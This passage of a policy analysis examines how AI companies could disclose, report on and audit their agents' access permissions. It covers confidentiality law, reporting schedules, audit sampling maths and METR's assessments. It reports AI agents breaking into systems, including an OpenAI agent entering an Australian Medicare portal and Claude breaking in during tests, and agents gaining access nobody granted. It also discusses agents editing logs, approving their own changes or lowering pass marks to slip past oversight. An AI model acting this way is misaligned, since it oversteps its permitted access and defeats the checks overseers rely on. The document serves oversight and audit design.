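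| **Their share of agent-hours** | About 40%, rounded to the nearest ten | 12,000 of 30,000 hours | Session logs |
| **Use of the permission** | Withheld | Six of the 20 agents edited the code in three months | The edits themselves |
| **Human approval** | Whether any agent can approve its own change | How many can, and for which kinds of code | The approval settings |
| **Systems** | "Training code" | The type of system and its main safeguards | Names, locations and configurations |
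| **Timing** | Delayed by three months | Sent when the figures are ready | Available on request |

Rounding a percentage hides less than it seems to. If a company reports that 2% of its 1,000 agents have write access, a reader can work out that the number is between 15 and 24. A company that considered that range sensitive would have to round the total as well. But revealing that about 20 agents have write access accounts for very little of the danger of disclosure, so rounding the total would mostly make the figure less useful.

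Rounding does matter near zero. If the company reported that "under 1%" of its agents can approve their own changes, a reader couldn't tell whether there were no such agents or nine. For permissions this dangerous, the company should state in its public summary whether any agent has them.

A plain "yes" would alert attackers to a weakness. The delay reduces this risk by giving the company three months to fix the weakness before the public learns of it, though the regulator would learn at once. Security researchers often handle software flaws similarly, telling the maker first and publishing later. The delay should have a fixed end, or a company could keep a bad answer private indefinitely by promising to fix the weakness.

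Normalising the figures would hide the amounts but reveal how fast they grow. If agents with write access worked 12,000 hours in one period and 18,000 in the next, the company could publish an index that rose from 100 to 150. Hiding how much agent labour it uses would protect its strategy, but the 50% growth is the part most likely to alarm a rival. A regulator needs the amounts, so an index suits the confidential report poorly. It suits the public summary only where racing between developers is a minor concern.

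### What confidentiality law protects

California offers the clearest protection. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request state documents. A company that put its access figures in a summary would not have to prove that each one was a trade secret.

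The same provisions could keep the figures from people who ought to see them. SB 53 allows the office to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual report, due from 2027, will cover only critical safety incidents. Only a few officials could therefore see an alarming figure, and the legislators who required the summary might never learn of it.

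SB 53 takes a better approach to documents that companies must publish, such as their safety frameworks. A company may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a public access summary followed this rule, readers would at least know that a figure was missing, and an investigator could later check whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

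New York's quarterly summaries are also confidential, according to Charnock and colleagues. They point out that companies could still produce public reports with little extra work by redacting the summaries they already have to write for the two states.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information it obtains. The Commission must request only data it strictly needs, store the data securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. A company might cite the limit on requests to argue that the AI Office needs a count of agents with write access but not their names.

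Charnock and colleagues support redacted public disclosures by citing an older precedent from drug regulation. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 20.61, prevents the agency from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies submit. A drug maker can therefore give the agency details of its manufacturing process without revealing them to competitors. The rule's description of trade secrets concerns how a company makes its product, so it fits a training method much better than a count of agents. The count might still qualify as confidential commercial information if the company customarily keeps it private.

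These laws restrict what officials may release. They don't stop someone from stealing a report or an official from mislaying one.

### Safeguards for the people who see the records

RUSI's paper is the most practical source on preventing leaks, although it covers independent evaluators who need access to closed AI models and expressly excludes government regulators. Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops in late 2025 and advice from 39 experts, with support from Google. Most of the methods should also work for permission records because they come from ordinary computer security.

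The paper gives examples of outsiders losing control of what AI companies shared with them. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. A contractor working on Anthropic's models kept guidance on which websites to use for training in a folder that anyone could open. Hurel and colleagues report no evidence that anyone misused the folder.

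The paper also rates how risky different kinds of access are. It rates evaluation results among the least dangerous overall, but with a high risk of accidental exposure. A report on agents' permissions is more like evaluation results than model weights. It is of limited use for copying a model, but people will email it, summarise it and leave it in shared folders. The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative, so they can guide where to take care but don't measure how often leaks happen.

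An on-site review of permission records could combine several of RUSI's recommendations:

- **Before the review,** the company checks the assessor's security and screens the people who will attend.
- **During the review,** each person signs in with a physical security key and sees only the records needed for the task. The computer prevents copying and logs the session.
- **After the review,** the login expires automatically and the assessor destroys any sensitive data it holds. The contract requires prompt notice of any breach.

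Some of these controls would make it harder to investigate the developer. Hurel and colleagues assign nearly all the technical controls to the developer, which makes sense when both sides want an honest evaluation. But if an assessor suspected managers of concealing a permission, a log of the files the assessor opened would reveal that suspicion to those managers. To prevent this, an independent party could hold the logs until the review ended.

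A ban on copying also leaves the assessor without evidence if the company later disputes the assessor's findings. To prevent this, the company could be required to keep an exact copy of whatever the assessor saw, an idea drawn from California's five-year rule for redacted documents.

The paper considers only risks that people cause or make worse, so it doesn't cover the risk of a misaligned agent reading the records. To prevent that, a company would have to store its reports, and the logs of any review, on systems that its own agents can't access. It would also have to compile the most sensitive parts without using those agents.

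### Should any of the figures be public?

The main argument for publication is that a regulator may fail to act. It may lack staff or legal power, or its leaders may prefer not to confront a large company. Under California's confidentiality rules, voters would have trouble noticing if the Office of Emergency Services received a summary showing that agents could switch off a company's monitors and did nothing. If the figures were published, researchers could press the company directly and voters could press the regulator.

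Charnock and colleagues note that publication also lets people check a company's later claims against its earlier ones, and that employees could recognise a false figure that no regulator would question. They also cite a 2005 study that found employees tend to work better when they expect an audit. This is weaker support for publication, because the study concerned individual employees and a confidential audit might have the same effect.

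Rounding public figures and delaying their release protects fairly well against attackers and against rivals looking for research plans. It does much less to prevent racing between companies, and it can't keep the figures out of the training data for other companies' models. Publication also gives companies the strongest reason to stop measuring, because the figures could embarrass them.

Reporting only to regulators avoids much of this. A company can give exact numbers and admit weaknesses without revealing them to competitors, and the regulator can ask follow-up questions. But the report could still be stolen or read by the company's own agents, and a company that fears enforcement may still avoid measuring. Confidential reporting also doesn't prevent racing, because companies can still announce whatever figures make them look advanced, as Anthropic did when it said that Claude leads 26%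 of its AI research. If every less flattering figure went only to regulators, the public would see the companies' progress but not how exposed they are, and rivals would still have a reason to speed up.

Publishing a few figures therefore seems better than publishing none. The best ones to publish show whether people still control the work but reveal little about its speed or direction. Examples are whether any agent can approve its own change to a monitor and what share of training-pipeline changes an expert reviews. Figures on monitoring gaps and on growth in agents' computing allowances should go only to regulators, because they are the most likely to spur a rival or help a misaligned model. Regulators could also publish which companies have filed and which measures each one left blank, so that voters could see whether the system was working without any permissions being revealed.

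## How often should the figures be reported?

A company can give an agent new access in minutes, but a regulator that reads quarterly reports may not learn of it for months. More frequent reports would shorten the delay, though they would take more work to write and read. Companies could report with each model release, at fixed intervals, after significant changes, or through a continuous feed. Existing laws combine several of these schedules.

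### Intervals already in law

California requires large developers to submit a summary every three months by default, but they may follow another "reasonable" schedule if they tell the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in writing. The California Legislature neither defined "reasonable" nor required the office to agree. Cal OES's page for developers, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes the clause without explaining which schedules qualify. A company could therefore try reporting once a year, and the state would have to argue that a year is too long. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) instead requires New York's own office to agree to a different schedule.

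| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| **California:** summary of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| **New York:** the same summary, from 1 January 2027 | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| **EU Code of Practice:** updated Model Report | After changes that materially undermine the provider's earlier safety justification |
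| **California:** critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| **New York:** critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| **EU Code of Practice:** serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| **California and New York:** imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police |

New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

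Legislators get reports much later than regulators do. California's first yearly report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due in 2028. The New York office may add to its report anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include trends in agents' access.

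### Releases, fixed dates, changes or a continuous feed

Reporting at each model release would take the least extra work, because developers already publish a system card with most new models and could add a section on internal use. Readers would learn how agents helped build the released model. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate periodic reports because research and testing unconnected to a release could otherwise go unreported. Release reports would also stop if companies stopped publishing system cards, and they would not cover models that are never released.

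A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, since anyone can tell when a report is late. It also produces evenly spaced figures, which make trends easier to see. But the company has to report even when little has changed, and under a quarterly schedule the regulator may not hear of a major change for almost three months. Kwon and Casper warn that quarterly reports on fast-changing systems may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

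Reports on significant changes would arrive sooner and focus on the changes that matter. But the company has to notice each change and decide whether it is significant. If a regulator hears nothing for two months, it can't tell whether access stayed the same or the company overlooked a change. Charnock and colleagues also expect that frequent changes could strain a company's staff and tempt the company to rush its reports.

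Nuclear power is the nearest comparison for a continuous feed. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An AI company could similarly send a regulator a record of every permission as soon as an administrator grants it. The regulator would then see even a permission that lasted an hour.

But the regulator would have far more to read. If 30,000 agents each received two temporary permissions a day, the feed would contain 60,000 new entries daily, with little to explain why an agent needed any of them. It would also omit access that agents obtained without being granted it, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. And a live list of permissions would be more useful to an intruder than a three-month-old one. Having inspectors read the records on company premises would reduce that danger.

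### The 90-day rule

Charnock and colleagues combine two of these schedules, proposing that a developer report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. If a company reported on 1 January and gave agents write access to its monitors on 10 January, it would have to report again straight away instead of waiting until 1 April. If the company failed to recognise the change as significant, the regulator would still get a report in April.

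The rule depends on what counts as significant, which Charnock and colleagues leave partly to future work. They suggest building on a test from Delaney and colleagues, who would require a developer to send an update within 14 days when a change invalidates its "safety case", the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Charnock and colleagues would also require an update for any new use of agents for privileged work, such as generating training data, even if the developer thinks its safety case still holds.

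Delaney and colleagues' test doesn't fit access perfectly. They treat adding a single new tool as a minor change, which makes sense for a calendar tool but not for one that can edit a monitor's settings. Under their scheme, an increase in opportunity can call for a new report, but only if the system is riskier than any the developer has released. Their examples of such systems are more capable models, models with fewer safety features and models trained in unusual ways, but not models with wider permissions. A company that gave a publicly released model write access to its monitors might therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

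A list of specific access changes would leave less room for that argument. The following examples are illustrations, and none comes from a law or a published proposal:

- For the first time, an agent can change live training code, model weights or a monitor without human approval.
- Agents that can already change the training code gain the ability to change the monitors as well.
- The number of agents with write access to the training code doubles, and rises by at least 20.
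- The company stops requiring a person to approve training runs above a set size.
- Agents with write access run unmonitored for more than a day.

A company should compare its current figures with those in its last report, because small additions can add up to a large increase that daily comparisons would miss. Suppose 20 agents have write access and the company adds one more each day. No single addition raises the total by more than 5%, but after 20 days the total has doubled.

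Charnock and colleagues' rule also leaves open whether a report on a change restarts the 90 days. If it does, a company that reports a change on day 60 won't have its next regular report due until day 150, and its reports will cover periods of different lengths. Keeping the quarterly dates fixed and treating reports on changes as additional would make the figures easier to compare.

To limit the burden of reporting, Delaney and colleagues propose matching the depth of each report to the increase in capability or risk since the last one. After a large increase, a company would submit a comprehensive report with intensive work such as red-teaming. In a quarter with little change, it could mostly reaffirm its previous safety case, refer to recent evaluations that are still valid, and update statistics such as access counts and security incidents.

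This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, but it lets the company judge how much the risk has grown. The analysis can safely be shorter in a quiet quarter. The company should still report the same access figures every time, because a slow rise may not be visible otherwise.

### Quarterly and annual reports on the same rise

Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of its AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. A figure reported once a year can therefore be badly out of date within six months.

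A company that reported each February would have given the figure as under 1%, and readers would have had no update for a year, even though the true share would have been at least 26 times as high by August. If the company had reported each August instead, readers would have seen the whole rise at once but could not have told whether it took a year or six weeks.

Quarterly reports at the end of February, May and August would have added a figure for May. Suppose the share began at 1%. The May figure would have been about 13.5% if the share rose by the same number of percentage points each month, or about 5% if it grew by the same proportion each month. A regulator would have seen from either figure that AI was taking over research quickly, three months before the share reached 26%. Even 5% would have been a fivefold increase in one quarter.

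Even quarterly figures go out of date. If the company needed a month to prepare each report, the regulator would still have been relying on the May figure in late September.

Requiring a report whenever the share changed enough could have produced reports sooner, depending on the threshold. A company that reported every doubling from 1% would have filed at 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. If the share rose by equal amounts each month, three of those four reports would have arrived in the first two months, while AI still led less than a tenth of the work. A company that reported every ten percentage points would have filed only at about 10% and 20%. If the share instead grew by a constant percentage each month, the 10% report would have come more than four months into the rise.

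Agents' permissions can change even faster than the level of automation. A company needs time to hand 25% of its research to AI, but one administrator could give every agent write access in an afternoon. The case for reporting changes between quarterly dates is therefore stronger for access than for automation.

### Snapshots, averages and maximums

A quarterly report may describe only the last day of the quarter. That can mislead by accident, because companies withdraw a project's permissions when it ends. A company that wanted to look careful could also withdraw permissions just before the count and restore them a day later.

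The table shows three invented 90-day quarters at a company that counts agents with write access to its training code.

| What happened | Last day | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents had access throughout | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 agents had access for 60 days, then 20 | 20 | 140 | 200 |
| 500 agents had access for one day in the middle, and 20 on every other day | 20 | about 25 | 500 |

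The last-day count is 20 in every case. The average shows the two-month project but barely registers the one-day spike. The maximum shows the spike but not how long it lasted. A regulator needs both figures, along with the last-day count, which shows where the next quarter starts.

An average also has to cover the whole quarter. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting internal models' average share of computing over the month before publication. That is better than a single day's figure, but the same method would give 20 for the company with the two-month project, because the project ended before the last month began.

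If a company's systems record when administrators grant and withdraw each permission, it can calculate the figures for each day afterwards and attach them to its quarterly report. The regulator would then have about 90 values for each measure, without a live connection that an intruder could exploit. Yes-or-no answers, such as whether any agent could approve its own change to a monitor, should also cover the whole quarter.

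### The Medicare portal incident

Even good quarterly figures can't replace prompt warnings about incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

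The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

- **19 June:** The agent broke into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
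- **10 September:** After another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

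A quarterly report would not have warned Australia in time. OpenAI would have filed its April–June figures in July, apparently before it knew of the breach, and its July–September figures in October, after the government had heard about it. Counts of agents' permissions would not have helped either, because the portal belonged to someone else and nobody had given the agent access to the non-public data.

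A deadline that started on 12 August would have required an earlier warning. California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, and New York's 72 hours on 15 August, nearly four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. These dates are only a comparison, because New York's law was not yet in force, the breach probably fell outside California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and neither law requires a company to notify a foreign government. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because that delay depended on how well the company monitored its agents.

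The unread email also shows that there must be a reliable place to send a warning, as well as a deadline for sending it. California has an online portal for incident reports, and Cal OES also uses it for the periodic summaries.

Quarterly reports are still useful after an incident. OpenAI's next report could have given the dates of the breach, its discovery and the warning to Australia, so that a regulator could compare the delays between them with those in other incidents. It should also have corrected the April–June figures, which would otherwise still omit the breach.

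## How can outsiders check the figures?

A company's figures can be wrong for reasons other than late discoveries like the Medicare breach. Its list of agents may have gaps, an agent may have deleted part of a log, or a manager may have chosen a denominator that makes the figures look better. A regulator who receives only the finished report can't tell whether any of these things happened.

An outsider has to check that the list of agents and systems is complete, that the permission records match what agents can do, that nobody has altered the logs, and that the company calculated the figures correctly.

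### From the list of agents to the final sum

Completeness is the hardest of these to check, because an agent missing from the list leaves no entry to examine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports, for example, that in July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and disclosed three break-ins. That count was correct for the transcripts searched, but the search had missed a set that staff found in August while assembling files for METR. The missed set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

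Financial auditors can test whether accounts are complete by picking items from a separate record, such as a warehouse's delivery notes, and looking for each one in the accounts. An auditor could check a company's inventory of agents in the same way, using records the company has to keep for other reasons. For example, the auditor could pick 100 computing jobs from the cluster's billing records and ask which agent or person started each one. If seven belong to agents missing from the inventory, the inventory is incomplete, and every percentage calculated from it leaves those agents out.

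Auditors need to test permission records in practice because agents may have access that no administrator granted, as in the Hugging Face incident. For example, an auditor could log in to an agent account that the records list as having read-only access to a monitor's settings and try to change a setting.

AI agents may be able to edit the logs used to examine them, a problem that auditors of banks or factories rarely face. An October 2026 article on this danger, summarised on METR's *Updates* page, recommends that companies treat observability tools, the software that records what their systems do, as security-critical infrastructure. One ordinary precaution is to send each log entry immediately to a separate store that no agent can write to. Another is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. Neither precaution helps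 if an agent stops the system from writing the entry. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing logs from different systems. For example, a job that the cluster ran at 3:10 would need explaining if the agent's own log showed nothing between 3:00 and 3:30.

The calculation is the easiest part to check, because the auditor can recompute the figure from the raw records. This would expose a company that reported the share of all changes that were reviewed as if it covered only changes made by agents.

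### An audit of one claim

Suppose a company reports that no agent changed evaluation code without human approval last quarter. The audit below is a hypothetical example based on ordinary audit practice.

The auditor first checks how the report defines its terms. "Evaluation code" should cover the test questions, scoring rules and pass marks as well as the program that runs them. An agent that lowers a pass mark from 90% to 70% has changed the outcome without changing the program. A change should count once it takes effect, so that proposals people rejected stay out of the total. "Human approval" should mean that a named person approved that exact version beforehand.

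The auditor next needs to define the population, the full set of events to sample from. The company will probably offer a list of changes that agents made. An auditor shouldn't use it, because agents that work through engineers' logins may be recorded as engineers, and if the list omits their changes, no sample from it can include them. It is safer to take every change to evaluation code from the code-hosting system's own history, whoever is named as the author. Suppose there were 40,000 such changes.

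The auditor then compares that history with a second record. The system that runs the company's evaluations can log which version of the code each one used. If a version ran but does not appear in the history, the code must have been changed some other way, perhaps by someone editing it directly on a machine. The auditor adds those changes to the population too.

Only now does the auditor draw a sample. The auditor picks the random numbers, after the quarter has ended, so that nobody at the company can tidy up the chosen cases in advance. For each one, the auditor opens the raw log entries and answers these questions:

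1. Did an agent write any of the change, including under a person's login?
2. Who approved it, and did the approval come before the change took effect?
3. Is the version that the person approved the same as the version that went live?
4. Did a person control the approving account at that moment, for example by touching a physical security key?

The third question is for finding cases where an agent gets approval for a harmless version and then adds another edit. The fourth matters because an agent that can write code through an engineer's login may be able to approve it through the same login. The auditor needs the raw logs because a summary table from the company would answer neither question.

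### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor checks 60 random changes and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of unapproved agent changes were *p*, the chance of drawing 60 clean cases in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 5%. If the share were at least that high, a sample this clean would turn up no more than one time in 20. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

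| Random changes checked, with no exceptions | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Unapproved changes this allows among 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 1,950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 40 |

The company claimed zero violations, but finding none in 60 cases is compatible with nearly 2,000 overall. Even finding none in 3,000 cases is compatible with about 40. A single violation would disprove the claim, and if it were found among 60 cases, it would raise the upper bound on the violation rate to about 7.7%.

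Sampling is especially poor at finding rare, deliberate acts. A misaligned agent might need only a handful of changes to get a dangerous model through its tests. If five of the 40,000 changes lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 3,000 would have about a 32% chance. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 18,000 changes.

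To check a claim that no changes went unapproved, the auditor should have a computer compare all 40,000 changes with the approval records and list every change that lacks a match. This takes little work once the records exist. People can then check whether the approvals are genuine in a random sample of the matched cases, which gives a rough upper limit on how many are false. If the company had claimed instead that people approved at least 90% of changes, a moderate sample would have been enough on its own.

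Neither check shows that the approvers understood what they approved, which is what tests with planted flaws are for.

### METR's three exercises

As far as the public evidence shows, no AI company has published the kind of figure this audit would test. The nearest precedents are three exercises that METR carried out in 2026. They dealt with companies' risks and research speed, but they show what companies will let outsiders see and publish.

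METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and additions in response, but no company had the right to approve the text.

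In METR's pilot, a company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a removal only when it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting details were removed without a note. Companies could also withdraw without this being disclosed, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

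METR's review would have been a weak check on a figure for AI agents' access. METR ran its own tests on the models, and one of its researchers attacked Anthropic's monitors from inside the company. But METR lists information from the companies among its main evidence on monitoring. If a company had forgotten to include a few hundred agents when it described its systems, METR probably wouldn't have corrected the error.

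METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its updates page listed no report from it on 23 November, but the page doesn't list the first round's report either, so a second may exist elsewhere. The page does list a narrower test from October, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

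The second exercise was much lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find a bad argument, but they cannot discover that the company miscounted its agents. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions.

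Even a review of this kind can help with redactions if the reviewers see both versions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so reviewers could judge whether the company was hiding something important. Reviewers do not always make that judgement. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see, but METR reviewed the report's section on automated research without assessing whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

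### The November assessment and its redactions

The third exercise, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), went deepest. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

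Readers can check little of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that redactions existed, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

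Pistillo and colleagues call METR's assessment the most extensive independent one so far and use it to argue that voluntary arrangements won't be enough in the long run. They write that the public version lacks most of the "decisive" evidence. METR's account supports them on how much is missing, but "decisive" is too strong, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Pistillo and colleagues also report, citing METR, that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic gives to safety work dropped out of the assessment midway. If so, METR did not confirm the share that Anthropic had published in September.

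Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what is driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR worries about.

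Keeping information from competitors is a reasonable argument for withholding research methods, but it applies much less to access figures. An auditor can write "we compared all 40,000 changes with the approval records and found three without approval" and reveal almost nothing about how to train a model.

### Who should do the checking?

The cheapest checkers already work at the company or could join it. Internal auditors examine a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide what they could examine into three levels:

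- **Models,** including whether tests for dangerous abilities give reliable results.
- **Systems,** including access controls, logs, monitors and the protection of weights.
- **Governance,** including who can approve a release and how warnings reach the board.

Access figures belong mostly to the second level. Gomez and colleagues think that the skills of ordinary IT and security auditors transfer well there, while audits of models need scarce AI safety specialists and lose their value faster as models change. A competent bank auditor could test most of a permission list, but a specialist would still have to judge whether a particular edit had weakened an evaluation.

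The company can keep the audit function in-house, hire an outside firm, or combine the two under a chief audit executive on its own staff. Gomez and colleagues see the mixed arrangement as a way to let employees handle the most sensitive records while outsiders add credibility. They also note that developers were then releasing a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three releases at once. Permission records suit more frequent checks, because a script can run the same comparison every night.

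An internal auditor can probably see more than anyone else on this list, but has the most trouble persuading outsiders. The company pays the auditor, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies that their founders still run. Some internal checks are even less independent. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the assessment of its own risks. Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, but regulators should not treat its review as independent.

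Outside auditors have fewer ties to the company, but they need a standard to test against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that someone could verify or refute, she writes, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She is right about a claim such as "our models are very unlikely to sabotage research", but auditors can already test a claim that no agent can approve its own changes to a monitor. Access figures may be one of the few parts of this subject that auditors could start checking before the science of misalignment matures.

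Embedded evaluators can see a developer's work more closely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. The company gave up the right to block METR's publications and may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe what it had to remove and say whether it agrees with the removal.

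These terms are much better than those of the earlier exercises, but they apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Groups in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only group in the top tier when the scheme began.

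Researchers working inside a developer can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report. An engineer might mention to them that a whole team's agents run under one shared login, which no published percentage would reveal. But METR has only six researchers at Anthropic. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process. METR's researchers also lack bank examiners' legal authority, since they are at Anthropic by invitation.

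His criticism is fair if the six are supposed to vouch for the whole company, but less fair if they are only checking a specific claim about permissions, which a few people with good scripts and full access to the logs could test in weeks.

Government inspectors could have the strongest position, because a legislature can give them the power to enter a company's premises, demand records and punish lies. The difficulty is finding inspectors with the right skills, because the state offices that receive internal-use summaries are small and AI companies pay far more than a state does. Inspectors who have never worked with a company's systems also may not know which log to ask for.

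| | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal auditors** | Potentially everything | Low: the company employs them, though they report to the board | Good on systems; may need help with models |
| **Outside auditors** | What the contract or law allows | Medium: the company usually pays | Good on records and controls; varies on AI |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Close to an employee's | Medium: often unpaid, but there by invitation | High on AI; small teams |
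| **Government inspectors** | Whatever the law allows | High from the company, less so from politics | Often low at first |

These checks work best together. Internal auditors could run the nightly comparison, an outside auditor could repeat it each year from raw logs, and embedded evaluators could look for systems missing from the inventory. An inspector could then spot-check all three. Pistillo and colleagues similarly want independent third parties, government assessors or a mix of both to examine companies' reports.

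### What the law says about auditors

The audits that Illinois will require, from 2028 at the earliest, may not cover agents' permissions. California has focused on the auditors instead. As of 1 July 2026, the state had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. The version of the bill before the committee would set up a seven-member commission by July 2027 to write the standards that auditors use and review them at least once a year, but it would not require independent audits. Two members would come from businesses that develop or use AI. The others would include an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, and the president of the state's accountancy board.

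The commission would write two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would cover compliance with state law, so it might have the same gap on permissions as the Illinois audits. An "advanced" standard would also cover whether a developer has followed its own internal safety protocols, which could include a rule that agents never approve their own changes. But the bill would impose no liability just for failing to meet a standard, so a company could decline the advanced audit without penalty.

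SB 813 would also have the commission decide how to suspend or remove auditors from a state register. Grounds would include material misrepresentation in an audit report, conflicts of interest and inadequate records. A register would matter most to firms that audit for a living, because the risk of losing all future business in California gives them a reason to refuse when a client asks for a more favorable report. The bill would take effect only if AB 1405, the Legislature's companion measure on AI auditors, also became law.

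No federal law requires audits yet. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the White House Accord, which includes an external auditor, is voluntary. UA.News says the accord's six signatories agreed to independent evaluations, but a company could choose a lenient auditor or show a strict one very little without breaking any law.

### Assessors who depend on goodwill

An assessor who needs a company's permission to return next year has a reason to go easy on it. METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions during the work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

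METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. Its *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive the loss of free tokens, but it could not assess a company's internal agents if that company refused access.

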